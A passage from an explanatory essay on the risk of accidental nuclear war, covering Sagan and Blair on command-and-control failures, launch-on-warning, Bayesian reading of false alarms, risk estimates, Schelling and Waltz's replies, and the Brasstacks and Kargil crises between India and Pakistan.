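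Counting close calls is not enough to establish how likely disaster was, because nobody knows how dangerous each one was. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation calculates that if each of 20 close calls had a 1% chance of ending in disaster, the chance of surviving them all was 82%. If the chance was 0.1% each time, the figure is 98%, and if it was 10%, the figure is 12%.

During the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers compared the displays with independent sensors, as the system's designers intended, and reached the right answer each time. Brown's reading is largely correct for those alarms, at least in peacetime. The cases from the Cuban missile crisis support Sagan better. At Volk Field, someone had to drive after aircraft that were already moving to stop them. At Moorestown, the planned checks were missing, and at Malmstrom, officers had removed a safeguard themselves. The safeguards were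 weakest during the crisis, when leaders were most likely to believe a false report. SAC's record in that period was still impressive in other ways, since its bombers flew about 20 million miles on airborne alert without a reported accident.

High reliability theorists disputed how Sagan had set up his test. Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, credits him with first presenting their work and Perrow's as rival theories. Todd La Porte replied in 1994 that his group's research followed up Perrow's and did not compete with it. Perrow disagreed, and questioned whether the group had stayed objective about organizations it had grown close to. La Porte's reply is partly persuasive, because his group had not claimed that every disciplined organization would match the few it studied. But if the findings are limited in that way, they give little reason to expect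 nuclear forces to be safe. Sagan and Perrow relied on documents written after something had gone wrong, while La Porte's group also watched ordinary work, so each side was likely to see more of what it expected.

The sociologist Lee Clarke went further than Sagan, writing in a review quoted by Princeton University Press that Sagan's stories "drive a wooden stake through the heart of rational choice nuclear deterrence theory". This is an overstatement, because the close calls are strong evidence against the assumption that leaders control what their forces do, but little evidence about whether a rational leader would choose to attack a country that can retaliate.

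Sagan himself judged the armed forces more kindly. In a passage reproduced by the blogger Milan, he wrote that political leaders had asked the military "to do the impossible" by requiring it to meet both demands of the always/never dilemma. He thought the commands had met them with less success than people knew, but "with more success than we should have reasonably expected".

Sagan recommended that nuclear states improve their command systems and discourage other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. These aims may conflict. A government that spends billions on a safer arsenal signals that it intends to keep one, although the nuclear powers agreed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 to pursue disarmament. Other countries may then feel less bound by their own commitment not to build weapons. If more of them build weapons, more organizations could have accidents, and the reforms could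 make nuclear war more likely in the long run. Safer arsenals might also make abolition seem less urgent.

It is hard to know how much such signals influence a country's decision to build a bomb. Some remedies also avoid the problem by reducing what nuclear forces do. Ending the airborne alert took armed bombers out of the sky, and giving officers more time to check a warning requires no new weapons. But taking more time is risky for a state that plans to fire its missiles before the enemy's land. The alarm of 3 June 1980 took 32 minutes to resolve, longer than the 25 to 30 minutes' warning that the best American satellites gave of a real attack.

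## What did Blair find in the systems for launching nuclear weapons?

Both the United States and the Soviet Union prepared to fire their nuclear weapons before an attack landed. A country with a second-strike force should not need to do this, because enough of its weapons will survive to retaliate. Bruce Blair's explanation was that surviving weapons are useless unless someone with authority is alive to order their use and the order reaches the crews.

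*Strategic Command and Control* (Blair, 1985) argued that for 25 years American analysts had compared the two sides' forces and calculated how many weapons would survive a surprise attack, but had paid too little attention to the system that carried warnings and orders. Blair thought this system was so vulnerable that it ruled out effective retaliation and gave the Soviet Union an incentive to strike first. For *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), he also talked to Russian officers who had served in missile and submarine crews. He concluded that the Soviet Union generally controlled its weapons more tightly than the United States did, but that its command system was also highly vulnerable.

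Most of Sagan's close calls began with a fault or a mistake. Blair thought the launch plans themselves were dangerous even when everyone carried them out correctly, because they left so little time to check whether a warning was true.

### Surviving weapons and surviving orders

In the simple model of deterrence, r is the probability of retaliation. Blair's point is that r has several parts. Let s be the chance that enough weapons survive, a the chance that someone who can order their use also survives, and m the chance that the order then reaches the crews. Then

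r = s × a × m.

If s is 95%, a is 30% and m is 40% (all invented figures), the probability of retaliation is about 11%. Making every weapon invulnerable would raise it to 12%, but doubling the chance that someone survives to give the order would raise it to 23%. Analysts who studied only the weapons were therefore studying the factor that had the least effect on whether the country could retaliate.

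The main threat to a and m was decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts them off from their forces. In his review of Eric Schlosser's book, Blair reports that Schlosser obtained many secret American studies of this threat. All of them found that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill American political and military leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders. The United States could do the same to the Soviet Union, and its best weapon for this was the Titan II missile, which could destroy bunkers.

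The backups also had weaknesses. SAC kept a command plane called Looking Glass in the air at all times so that a general could send the launch order if SAC's headquarters was destroyed. A nuclear explosion high above the country might have brought the plane down, because it produces an electromagnetic pulse that can burn out electronics. Blair served in the Looking Glass unit in the early 1970s and recalls that nobody had much confidence the plane would survive or reach the crews by radio. SAC also had six missiles that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and could broadcast the order from space. But the crews who fired them usually needed to receive the order from a command plane first, so this backup depended heavily on the first one.

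### How both sides compensated

A country that might be unable to retaliate after an attack could instead launch on warning, firing before the attack lands. Blair argues that SAC's war plan made this a necessity as well as an option. Planners assigned some of the most important Soviet targets to land-based missiles that would survive only if crews launched them in time. By 1986, the plan covered about 16,000 targets in the Soviet bloc, and SAC could destroy them all only by firing first or on warning. Planners had assigned 69 weapons to a single radar near Moscow. Civilian officials responsible for nuclear policy could not inspect the book of options the president would use in an emergency until a defense secretary insisted in the 1980s.

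General Lee Butler, who commanded American strategic forces at the end of the Cold War, gave a similar account. Official policy assumed that the country could absorb the first wave of an attack and then respond. Butler said that the people who ran the forces never accepted this, and that the system they built pushed presidents "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Allison's Model II would predict this, since leaders can only choose among the options their organizations have prepared.

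The United States also relied on pre-delegation. Kennedy's advisers thought Eisenhower's arrangements could lead to an unauthorized launch and wanted to end them. Kennedy worried about overruling Eisenhower, a revered general, so he neither signed new letters of authority nor revoked the old ones. SAC's commander, Thomas Power, had no doubt that he could order an attack if he lost contact with the president. Blair believes the country came closer to such an attack in October 1962 than anyone realized, but he cites no specific incident to support this.

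Each squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles had five launch crews of two people. If an attack destroyed four crews, the fifth could still launch all 50 missiles after a delay of at least 30 minutes. If another crew had survived, it could veto the launch. Until 1977, crews did not need an unlock code from higher command to fire.

Soviet leaders refused to pre-delegate launch authority because they wanted control to stay at the top. They dug deep command bunkers and built Perimeter, a system often called the "dead hand", which entered service in 1985. Its sensors would detect the light, radiation, pressure and ground shocks of nuclear explosions. If leaders were dead or silent, Perimeter could pass a launch order to the missile forces. Blair describes the system as automating retaliation, but the exiled Russian businessman Khodorkovsky (2026) writes in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch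 order?* that a human was originally supposed to make the final decision. On that account, Perimeter was only semi-automatic and amounted to a limited form of pre-delegation.

None of these measures was fully reliable. A submarine close to the American coast could destroy Washington about six minutes after firing, possibly before anyone had warned the president. Blair concludes that planners on both sides therefore came to prefer striking first in a crisis, while their leaders were still alive and their communications still worked.

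Ellsberg's model shows why this would be dangerous. In the earlier example, a first strike was worth −90 because the enemy's submarines would retaliate, and a rational leader would wait unless an enemy attack was at least 90% likely. If the first strike would probably also stop the enemy from sending orders to its submarines, it might be worth −40 instead. The critical risk would then fall to 40%, so the submarines would do less to discourage a first strike even though they were as safe as before.

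### Minutes to decide

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) describes the American procedure for handling a warning. When one sensor reports a possible launch, officers hold a Missile Display Conference to investigate. If a second kind of sensor confirms the report, they hold a Threat Assessment Conference. The first sensor is usually a satellite that detects the rocket's heat, and the second is a ground radar that tracks the missile. If NORAD has high confidence that the attack is real, officers call a Missile Attack Conference and brief the president, who decides whether to fire.

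The time left for this decision depends on where the missiles come from and how much evidence the president wants. A missile fired from a silo in the other country takes up to 30 minutes to arrive. The table gives best guesses of the minutes available to decide. They are rounded from figures in Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement*, which took them from an earlier study.

| Apparent attack | One kind of sensor is enough | Both kinds must agree |
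|---|---|---|
| On the United States, from silos | 20 | 15 |
| On the United States, from submarines | 3 | 0 |
| On Russia, from silos | 16 | 11 |
| On Russia, from submarines | 0 | 0 |

Waiting for both kinds of sensor takes about five minutes when the attacking missiles are launched from silos. American officials call this more cautious version of launch on warning "launch under attack". After the president gives the order, crews can fire land-based missiles in about two minutes. Submarine missiles take about twelve, because their guidance gyroscopes must first spin up.

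Officers need about 3.5 minutes on average to resolve a first-stage alarm. Barrett and colleagues assume that these times follow an exponential distribution, so the chance that an alarm is still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/3.5), which is about 0.3% after 20 minutes and about 40% after three. Officers could therefore fail to identify a fault in time during an apparent attack from submarines, even if they would easily identify it during an apparent attack from silos.

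### How much should one alarm count?

Even a very good sensor can produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a sensor detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the periods when there is no attack. Let p be the probability that an attack is under way before anyone sees the alarm. By Bayes' rule, the probability after one alarm is

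0.99p / (0.99p + 0.001(1 − p)).

In peacetime, p might be one in a million. In a severe crisis, it might be one in a thousand.

| | Peacetime | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Before any alarm | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| One alarm | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two independent alarms | 50% | 99.9% |
| Two alarms with the same cause | 0.1% | 50% |
| One alarm while a second sensor sees nothing | 0.001% | 1% |

A single alarm in peacetime is almost certainly false. In the crisis, the same alarm is as likely to be true as false, even though the sensor is just as accurate. A second alarm in the crisis makes it nearly certain that an attack is under way if it is independent of the first, but it adds no evidence if both come from the same faulty computer.

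Real warning systems probably fall somewhere in between. If a tenth of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that also affects the second sensor, the probability of an attack after two alarms is only about 1% in peacetime and 91% in the crisis. The bottom row shows why working sensors that showed no missiles were so useful to officers in 1979 and 1980.

Blair wrote in his 1993 book, as quoted by Barrett and colleagues, that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and "strategic intelligence", meaning general evidence that an attack was likely. Positive reports from any two justified high confidence that an attack was under way. A crisis could itself supply the strategic intelligence, so one false alarm from the satellites or radars could be enough to convince NORAD.

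This rule reasonably gives a crisis and an alarm similar weight. In the illustration, moving from peacetime to the crisis multiplies the odds of an attack by about 1,000, and an alarm multiplies them by 990. But a crisis and one alarm, or two alarms without a crisis, raise the probability only to about 50%, which is far too low for an officer to report high confidence to a president with 15 minutes to decide.

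A crisis also makes false alarms more common, as in October 1962, when crews were using unfinished equipment and unfamiliar procedures. If the false-alarm rate rose tenfold to 1%, the probability of an attack after one alarm would be only about 9%. Yet NORAD's rules made it easier to conclude in a crisis that an attack was under way. Officers could treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as evidence of an attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. That fear was reasonable, but sensors also fail for ordinary reasons, so one breakdown and one false alarm could together look like a confirmed attack.

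### An estimate of the yearly risk

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate how often such events might lead to war. They built a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that would lead the United States or Russia to launch missiles after mistakenly concluding it was under attack. They ran the model 10,000 times, varying the uncertain quantities.

The model's data on false alarms came from the United States between 1977 and 1983. Officers held between 43 and 255 Missile Display Conferences a year. They held two Threat Assessment Conferences in each of three years and none in the other four. No false alarm is known to have led to a Missile Attack Conference. The model assumes that Soviet and Russian rates were similar to the American ones. Its most likely value for the yearly chance of a severe crisis is 2%, based on one such crisis, the Cuban missile crisis, in about 50 years.

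| | Median | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might believe a false alarm at any time | 0.9% a year | 2% a year | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would believe one only in a crisis | 0.3% a year | 1% a year | 0.001% to 5% |

The ranges are more informative than the medians. Over 50 years, a yearly risk of 0.02% gives a total risk of about 1%, while a yearly risk of 7% gives about 97%. History rules out very little of this range, because Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without such a war are statistically consistent with any yearly risk below about 8%.

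The weakest part of the estimate is the chance that a leader would fire. The model uses one relevant case. On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a missile from an American submarine, and President Boris Yeltsin did not retaliate. Starting from complete ignorance and adding this case, the statistical method gives an average launch probability of one-third. For crises, the model has no cases and uses one-half. Most people would probably consider both figures too high, and both result from a lack of evidence about how presidents would act.

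Even the Norwegian case is doubtful. Yeltsin said he had activated his nuclear briefcase, but a Russian general who was on duty told Blair that officers had called off the alarm before anyone contacted the president. In this account, Yeltsin re-enacted the event later to look tough during the war in Chechnya. If the general was right, the incident was less dangerous than people thought, yet removing it from the model would raise the assumed chance of a launch in peacetime from one-third to one-half.

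Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they probably overestimated some inputs but also left out many ways the systems could fail. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman discusses how hard it is to transfer such methods from nuclear power to deterrence. He roughly estimates the risk of nuclear war from all causes at 1% a year. That is similar to Barrett and colleagues' estimate, but the similarity is weak support because they used some of his assumptions about crises.

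The model is more useful for comparing remedies. In the model, crises occupy about 0.2% of the time but account for about half of the estimated risk. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check warnings, and the median yearly risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. If each country secretly took its forces off alert half of the time, the risk would fall to 0.5%. An enemy could not exploit this if it never knew when the forces were off alert. In 2016, a RAND report by Barrett found that the US government did not appear to have a consistent method for assessing the risk.

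### Was retaliation really in doubt?

Paul Davis, a former Pentagon official who analysed nuclear forces during the Cold War, disputes Blair's starting point. In *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, Davis (2019) writes that, by the most credible assessment in the mid-1980s, the United States would certainly retaliate with devastating force. He accepts that a surprise attack might have made the response less coherent.

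The algebra of deterrence supports Davis. Even the pessimistic example above left an 11% chance of retaliation, well over the 1% that was enough to deter an attacker with 99 times as much to lose as to gain. So Blair's claim that the weakness of the command system invited a Soviet attack seems too strong, since a Soviet leader could not have counted on every general, submarine crew and command plane failing at once.

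But the argument about launch on warning depends on what the defender's own planners feared, not on what an attacker would believe, and those planners prepared for the worst case. Davis himself writes that in an extreme crisis, military leaders might have told a president that nobody could be sure the command system would survive, so the president should fire as soon as an attack began. If an attack seemed imminent, they might have added that firing first was the country's only chance, even if a poor one.

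American officials have long denied that they rely on launch on warning. In 2007, Ambassador Christina Rocca disputed that American missiles were on "hair-trigger" alert. *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (Lewis, 2007) quotes Blair's reply that the procedure amounted to "going to war by checklist", with little margin for error. Lewis was unsure about the phrase "hair trigger" and noted that official policy was not to rely on launch on warning, but he agreed that leaders and crews might perform badly under such pressure.

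Both sides can be right, because a president can be free to wait while every plan and rehearsal assumes a quick launch. Davis writes that launching before impact was the operational default during the Cold War, despite what policymakers intended. He cites Blair and Butler for this, so his account is not fully independent of theirs, but he disagrees with Blair on enough other points that his agreement here is still some evidence.

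The Soviet half of Blair's argument is less certain. Blair wrote that the Soviet Union followed the United States in adopting launch on warning. But Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, says Soviet forces had relied mainly on absorbing an attack and then retaliating since the early 1970s. When the warning system detected an attack, leaders could issue a "preliminary command" that prepared the forces for retaliation but did not launch anything. If Podvig is right, Perimeter may have made the Soviet Union less likely to act on a false alarm, because a leader who expects retaliation even after a decapitating attack has less reason to fire on an ambiguous warning. Some Soviet preparations for launch on warning did exist, so the disagreement is about which plan Soviet forces mainly relied on.

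### The people who did not pass on the warning

Another reply to Blair is that human judgment has stopped every serious false alarm. The best-known case occurred on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected a false alarm and waited for other evidence instead of immediately reporting an attack to his superiors. No other evidence appeared. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

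Petrov's reasoning resembles the Bayesian calculation. An American first strike with five missiles was very unlikely, so one satellite report was not enough to make it believable. His decision removed one chance of disaster, but he could not have launched anything himself, and later steps in the process might still have prevented a launch if he had decided differently.

Chatham House, a research institute in London, examined 13 cases of near nuclear use since 1962. According to the Taipei Times (2014), it found that individuals had prevented nuclear use on several occasions, "often in disobedience of protocol and political guidance". This is only limited reassurance, because an officer who withholds a warning, unlike a sailor who stops flight operations on an aircraft carrier, may be breaking the rules, and the next officer may follow them.

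Training can also weaken this protection. Contributors to War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, argue that intensive practice for a surprise attack could push crews toward the "always" side of the always/never dilemma. In the 1990s, the US Navy changed its procedures to stop submarine crews from immediately obeying a launch order that arrived unexpectedly, because investigators had found that hackers could seize a radio transmitter used to send such orders. The Air Force did not make the same change for its Minuteman crews, because a delay could mean losing the missiles.

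Blair's remedy in 1985 was a policy of "no immediate second use". As the blogger Milan describes it, the United States would make itself unable to retaliate for 24 hours, so that leaders had time to think. This would remove the danger of launching on a false alarm, because no false alarm would last that long. But it would also require a command system that could survive a day under attack. Blair had argued that the country lacked one, so he wanted to strengthen the system first. In 2019, Davis similarly recommended that the United States plan to delay its response by many hours and keep launch under attack only as an option during an extreme alert.

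### Launch postures in 2026

Russia and the United States can still launch within minutes. The Odessa Journal, citing the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on missiles at high operational alert in January 2026, almost all of them Russian or American. The last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, New START, expired the following month.

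President Obama's 2013 guidance kept the option to launch on warning, and no later president has publicly given it up. In August 2026, the Pentagon was preparing new guidance. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reports that it would put more emphasis on limited and tactical nuclear options, and might reduce the requirement for long-range forces to limit damage by destroying enemy weapons before they are used. Blair thought that long lists of such targets were one reason SAC needed to fire early, so a shorter list could reduce some of that pressure. But a limited nuclear exchange would create the kind of crisis in which officers are most likely to believe a false alarm.

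The United States is also replacing much of its command system. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) notes that early-warning systems are already partly automated and that artificial intelligence could improve how officers process and verify information. An AI program could save minutes, but if it uses data from the same sensors, its agreement with them is not independent confirmation of an attack.

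Russia has recently upgraded a command bunker inside Mount Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) drew on military procurement records and presented the upgrade as the return of Perimeter, the "dead hand" system. Podvig replied that Russia had never switched the system off and that the evidence did not suggest any change in how it works. Khodorkovsky reports a more worrying claim by one of Perimeter's developers, that the modernized system can proceed without a final human decision once leaders have activated it in a certain mode. The claim comes from one person, and Podvig's reading of the documents does not support it.

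Russia's early-warning satellites may be a more immediate problem. Podvig wrote in his newsletter, *Russian Nuclear Forces*, in December 2025 that only one appeared to be working, though a few weeks later he wrote that they "may not be dead yet". Without satellites, Russian officers would have to rely on radars, which detect missiles later in flight, and could not check one kind of sensor against another. A country that planned to launch on warning would then have to act on weaker evidence in less time. If Podvig is right that Russia mainly plans to retaliate after an attack, the loss is less dangerous, because its leaders can wait until warheads explode before responding.

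## How do deterrence theorists answer, and what have India and Pakistan shown?

Deterrence theorists can accept that radars fail, pilots get lost and generals plan for early launch, and still argue that nuclear weapons keep the peace. Thomas Schelling published two of their main replies in 1960, before any of the organizational critics had written. Kenneth Waltz, Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal added others in the 1980s. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and both sides of the dispute can check their predictions against the two countries' conflicts since then.

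### Accidents and decisions

Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, wrote that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An explosion or a false alarm leads to war only if someone responds by attacking. Leaders would attack mainly out of fear that the enemy was about to strike and that they would lose their own weapons if they waited. If those weapons can survive a surprise attack, leaders can wait and find out what happened. The enemy, knowing this, has less reason to fear a hasty attack and can wait too. Schelling therefore treated accidental war as part of the ordinary problem of deterrence, and thought secure forces were the remedy for both.

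Schelling also distinguished a system prone to accidents from one prone to accidental war. Armed bombers in the air might crash more often than bombers on the ground, but a country with part of its force safely in the air has less reason to react quickly to ambiguous evidence. A country can protect its missiles by buying better warning systems or by making the missiles harder to destroy. If it relies on warning, it must risk either starting a war by mistake or losing its forces at every alarm. He preferred missiles that could survive without warning.

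The logic is sound, and Blair's proposal to delay retaliation for a day follows it closely, but the organizational critics object to its premises. Somebody always has to decide to fire, but in October 1962 that person could have been the pilot of a single fighter over Alaska. Submarines do little to relieve the pressure on a president who fears that orders won't reach them. Measures that make forces more secure can also produce false evidence of an attack. Airborne alert, Schelling's own example, created that risk at Thule, where a nuclear explosion on a crashing bomber would have looked to SAC like a Soviet strike.

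Schelling anticipated part of this criticism. He warned that small budgets could mean poor protection against malfunction and mischief. He also saw that if both sides went on high alert after an accident, neither might want to stand down first, even though the alert made further accidents more likely. He proposed planning a "synchronized relaxation" in advance. But he did not explain why armed forces would build the kind of system his argument requires, one that is well protected and able to wait.

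### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling (1980) went further in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, arguing that imperfect control can itself deter. A country cannot credibly threaten to start a war that would destroy it, but it can raise an alert or fight a limited war, either of which might lead to a larger war that nobody chose. The opponent can reduce this danger by backing down.

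Suppose, using invented figures, that an aggressor would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war and the territory it wants is worth 20. A 1-in-20 chance of war means an average loss of 50, which is more than the territory is worth. The defender also runs the risk, but has a 19-in-20 chance of avoiding war even if the threat fails. Such risks can accumulate over time. A 1% chance of war each week adds up to about 10% after ten weeks, which gives both sides a reason to settle early.

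Schelling imagined an ideal device for this purpose, a box with a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if it lands on the wrong number. The owner shows the opponent the odds and proves that the box will run until the opponent complies. Real nuclear forces have almost none of these properties. Kennedy did not know about most of the close calls in October 1962, so he could not adjust the risk. Khrushchev had never heard of the fighters in Wisconsin, so they could hardly have frightened him. Schelling could reply that leaders need only a general sense that alerts are dangerous, and both men did fear losing control. But a leader with only a vague fear cannot judge well how far he can safely go.

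Sagan and Suri (2003) argue in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* that President Nixon used an alert in October 1969 to try to convince leaders in Moscow and Hanoi that he would do whatever was necessary to end the Vietnam War. They write that officials fought some of his orders and ignored or only partly obeyed others, while military commanders carried out some orders more vigorously, in ways that suited their own organizations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that State Department historians with full access to the classified record could not definitively explain the alert's purpose. Soviet officers had far less information and would have struggled to interpret the signal.

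The political scientist Robert Powell raised a different problem. If leaders are rational and keep control, they will never choose suicidal escalation, so only accidents and irrational acts are left to chance. Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, answer that leaders still have to choose how to respond after an accident, and that anger, fear or a wish for revenge makes their choices unpredictable. This makes the threat believable again, but only by dropping the assumption that leaders are rational.

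Schelling's two arguments are also in some tension. He argued that secure forces make accidents nearly harmless, but also that alerts are dangerous enough to frighten an opponent. If alerts are that dangerous, accidents are still a serious problem between countries with secure forces. Schelling wanted to keep the risk as low as possible in general and raise it only in particular confrontations. This takes fine control over large organizations, and Sagan's evidence suggests that leaders do not have it.

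### Leaders who are sensitive to costs

Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that a slow spread of nuclear weapons might make the world more peaceful. He thought leaders could be deterred if they were "sensitive to costs", a description he took from Shai Feldman's work on Arab rulers, even if they did not make intricate calculations. Waltz pointed out that Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, whom many people considered irrational, became cautious when foreign retaliation threatened their hold on power.

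Nuclear weapons make it easy to see how destructive a war would be. Leaders who are unsure whether they would win a conventional war often guess too optimistically, but the prospect of nuclear war makes them unsure whether their country would survive. They do not need a close estimate of the enemy's forces to see that losing even a few cities would be a disaster.

Waltz applied this reasoning to how states manage their weapons as well as to whether they attack. He expected new nuclear states to hide their weapons, because bombs are small and easy to move. A country might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies, for example, and an attacker would have to find every real one. He also expected these states to take good care of their weapons, because a country accidentally hit by one of their warheads might retaliate.

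The second part of this argument is much weaker than the first. A leader can refrain from attacking by doing nothing, but keeping weapons safe requires many people to do the right thing every day. In *More Will Be Worse*, Sagan doubts that these people's interests always match the state's.

*Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review in The National Interest of Waltz and Sagan's book-length debate, criticizes both men. The reviewer argues that if Sagan worries only about organizations managing weapons badly, he concedes that a world of well-managed nuclear states would be stable. The reviewer disagrees, because even with perfectly secure forces, each side in a dispute would know that the other feared war and could try to exploit that fear. Britain and Germany did not want to fight each other in 1939, but they went to war over Poland because each hoped the other would give way. Waltz expected nuclear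 weapons to make their owners more cautious, but the reviewer points out that Soviet foreign policy hardened after the country's first nuclear test in 1949.

### Can a theory predict well from unrealistic assumptions?

Achen and Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, defended the theory against critics who used histories of particular crises. They argued that a theory of rational choice could be right without describing what goes on in leaders' minds, provided that states behave as if their leaders weigh probabilities and losses. They disagreed with each other about whether leaders really do this. They admitted that nobody had a fully satisfactory mathematical version of the theory, but compared it to Newton's laws, which people can rely on without fully understanding gravity.

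They also thought the critics had chosen their cases badly. When deterrence works, a state often decides not to challenge its rival, so there is no crisis for a historian to study. If deterrence prevented 95 of 100 possible challenges, a researcher who looked only at the other five would see only failures. Fearon (2002) showed that this selection also distorts comparisons among the crises that do occur. A state that expects its opponent to fight will start a dispute only if it badly wants to win. The most credible threats may therefore fail most often in those crises, even if such threats prevented many others.

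This is a serious objection to judging deterrence by its failures, though it doesn't make case studies useless. George and Smoke, whose earlier work was among the targets of the objection, noted in *Deterrence and Foreign Policy* (1989) that even Achen and Snidal accepted that case studies help develop theory.

This is a weaker answer to the organizational critics, because Sagan and Blair were interested in what armed forces do. A badly sited missile or an unauthorized launch is behaviour, whatever anyone was thinking. If the theory assumes only that states act as if they were rational, it should predict that they will protect and control their weapons, and that prediction can be checked.

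### Three requirements

Sagan (2001), in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, compares the theories using three requirements for stable deterrence. Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, observes that optimists and pessimists largely agree on these requirements but expect different results.

| Requirement | What Waltz expected | What Sagan expected |
|---|---|---|
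| No preventive war while a rival is building its arsenal | States hold back because the rival could rebuild or may already have a bomb | Military officers favour attacking early, so peace depends on civilian control |
| Forces that can survive a first strike | States easily hide and move a few weapons | Military routines give away locations, and officers neglect costly protection |
| No accidental or unauthorized use | Fear of retaliation makes states careful | Accidents happen despite that fear, and organizations learn little from them |

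The rivalry between India and Pakistan differs from the Cold War in ways that could support either side of the debate. The arsenals are smaller and simpler, but the two countries share a border and a violent dispute over Kashmir. Missiles can reach either capital within minutes. Civilians firmly control India's armed forces, while Pakistan's army controls its nuclear weapons even when a civilian is prime minister. David Karl, an optimist, argued in the 1990s that the superpowers' experience was a poor guide to new nuclear states, which would not build huge arsenals on constant alert.

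### Brasstacks, 1986–87

Sagan argues that military officers may favour preventive war because they are more likely than civilians to think war is inevitable, prefer to attack on their own terms, and are not responsible for what happens after victory. The American record fits his argument. In 1950, the US Air Force general Orvil Anderson publicly offered to destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites in a week, and lost his job. In 1954, the Air Force's chief of staff recommended a preventive attack. President Eisenhower rejected the idea, partly because he thought even a successful nuclear strike would lead to a long conventional war.

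In the early 1980s, senior Indian officers recommended an attack on Pakistan's nuclear facility at Kahuta, and Indira Gandhi's government rejected the idea. In late 1986, the Indian army began an exercise called Brasstacks near the Pakistani border, with about 250,000 troops carrying live ammunition and 1,500 tanks. Pakistan moved its own forces, India responded, and the crisis ended only after the two prime ministers spoke by telephone.

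Devin Hagerty, the leading optimist on South Asia, concluded that Brasstacks was an ordinary exercise, that Pakistan misread it, and that each side then mistook the other's precautions for preparations to attack. Sagan thinks India's army chief, General Krishnaswami Sundarji, wanted to provoke Pakistan into a response that would justify destroying its nuclear programme. An associate of Sundarji described such a plan, and Lieutenant General P. N. Hoon, who commanded India's western forces, wrote in his memoirs that Brasstacks "was no military exercise". Hoon added that the prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, did not know about the plan.

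These recollections came more than a decade later, and Hoon may have had his own reasons for blaming his former chief. But Brasstacks is still a better test than most, because Sagan suggested this reading before he saw the evidence. He offered it in 1997 as speculation from organization theory, and both accounts appeared in books published in 2000.

In January 1987, Gandhi considered attacking Pakistan first, including its nuclear sites. Sundarji said that India's cities could be protected from a counterattack but, when pressed, could not say how. A defence ministry adviser argued that the two countries had "already fought their last war". His view prevailed, and India did not attack. Civilian leaders weighed the consequences of war, as Waltz expected, but a general may have brought them close to war without telling them.

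### Kargil, 1999

Hagerty wrote in 1998 that no law in international relations was more "ironclad" than that nuclear states do not fight wars with each other. A year later, Indian intelligence discovered Pakistani soldiers in mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. Indian troops and aircraft attacked them for almost two months, and over 1,000 soldiers died. In July, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington and agreed to withdraw.

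At Kargil, Pakistani commanders apparently thought that nuclear weapons made a full war so unlikely that they could safely take territory in Kashmir. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox, because stability at the nuclear level makes smaller conflicts seem safer. Waltz, by contrast, had written that countries would not risk more with nuclear weapons than they had without them. During the fighting, army leaders insisted that there was "no chance" of a full-scale war, while Sharif said that he was trying to avoid a nuclear one. He had apparently approved the operation, but it's unclear how much the generals had told him about its size or likely consequences.

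Optimists can answer that nuclear weapons kept the 1999 war small. Indian forces stayed on their own side of the Line of Control, although crossing it would have made their task easier. In 1965 and 1971, before either country had nuclear weapons, fighting had spread along the international border. Sagan agrees that nuclear weapons made both governments more cautious. But the war of 1947–48 also stayed inside Kashmir, and neither country had nuclear weapons then. India also had a diplomatic reason for restraint in 1999, because it wanted Washington to put pressure on Pakistan.

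The restraint was also conditional. India's prime minister told the US government that he might have to order attacks into Pakistan, and American satellite images showed tanks and artillery being readied in Rajasthan. Indian officers believed that Pakistan had begun preparing its nuclear forces. Nuclear weapons probably helped limit the war, but they also seem to have encouraged the generals who started it.

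Each government then drew a dangerous lesson. India concluded that its threats to escalate had forced Pakistan to retreat. Pakistan's new military rulers, who overthrew Sharif that October, said he had lost his nerve and backed down unnecessarily. Each could therefore expect the other to give way next time, which is the kind of contest of resolve that the reviewer in The National Interest had in mind.

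### Hidden forces that were easy to find

Military routines have often revealed weapons that governments wanted to hide. In the 1970s, the Soviet navy sent unencrypted messages to its missile submarine base through an underwater cable, and posted a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor there. The crew of an American submarine found and tapped the cable. The US Navy could then follow the submarines that were supposed to be the safest part of the Soviet arsenal.

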